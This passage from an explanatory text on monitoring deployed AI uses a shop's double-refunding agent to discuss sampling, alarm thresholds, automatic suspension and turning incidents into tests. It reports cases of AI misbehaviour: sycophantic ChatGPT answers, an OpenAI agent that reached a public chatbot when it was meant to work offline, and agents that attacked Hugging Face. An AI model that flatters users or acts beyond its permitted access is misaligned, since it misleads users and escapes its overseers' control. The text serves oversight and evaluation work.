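- changes in what people ask it to do
- changes to the model, its instructions or the software around it

The shop needs to check a random sample of ordinary cases as well as complaints, because people seldom complain about a mistake in their favour. A customer who gets two refunds may say nothing, and many ChatGPT users gave the flattering answers a thumbs-up.

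The shop should also set the alarm level in advance. Suppose the agent paid twice in 2% of time-outs at release, and the shop checks 100 time-outs a week. An alarm set at six or more double payments a week would go off by chance about once every 65 weeks. If the true rate jumped to 10%, the alarm would have a 94% chance of going off in the first week. A rise to 5% would take two or three weeks to detect on average.

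An alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. During a training run on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after that, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the refund agent made 20 double payments an hour, the same delays would allow five before the alert and 50 after it. The shop would prevent many more double payments by letting the software suspend payments automatically than by making the alarm faster.

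### Turning an incident into a new test

After stopping the harm, the evaluator should find out whether the release tests left out the requirement, measured it through a poor proxy, or detected a failure that an average then hid.

Unless an average simply hid the failure, the evaluator then writes a new test and runs it on two versions of the system. The version that caused the incident should fail, and a version known to behave properly should pass. For sycophancy, OpenAI had both the update it withdrew and the earlier version it restored. A company should therefore keep faulty versions to use as seeded faults when it checks new tests.

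The test cases should vary the circumstances of the incident. A test that only repeats the time-out that led to a double refund could miss one that happens after a lost connection. The evaluator can also add the requirement to live monitoring, in case the new test is incomplete.

OpenAI now does some of this routinely. It said in 2025 that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it set new safety and security requirements, and once these were in place it restarted a large paused training run on 28 August 2026 (OpenAI). It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, but an October 2026 update to two existing models has its own safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The report has separate sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and performance in cases that users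 had flagged.
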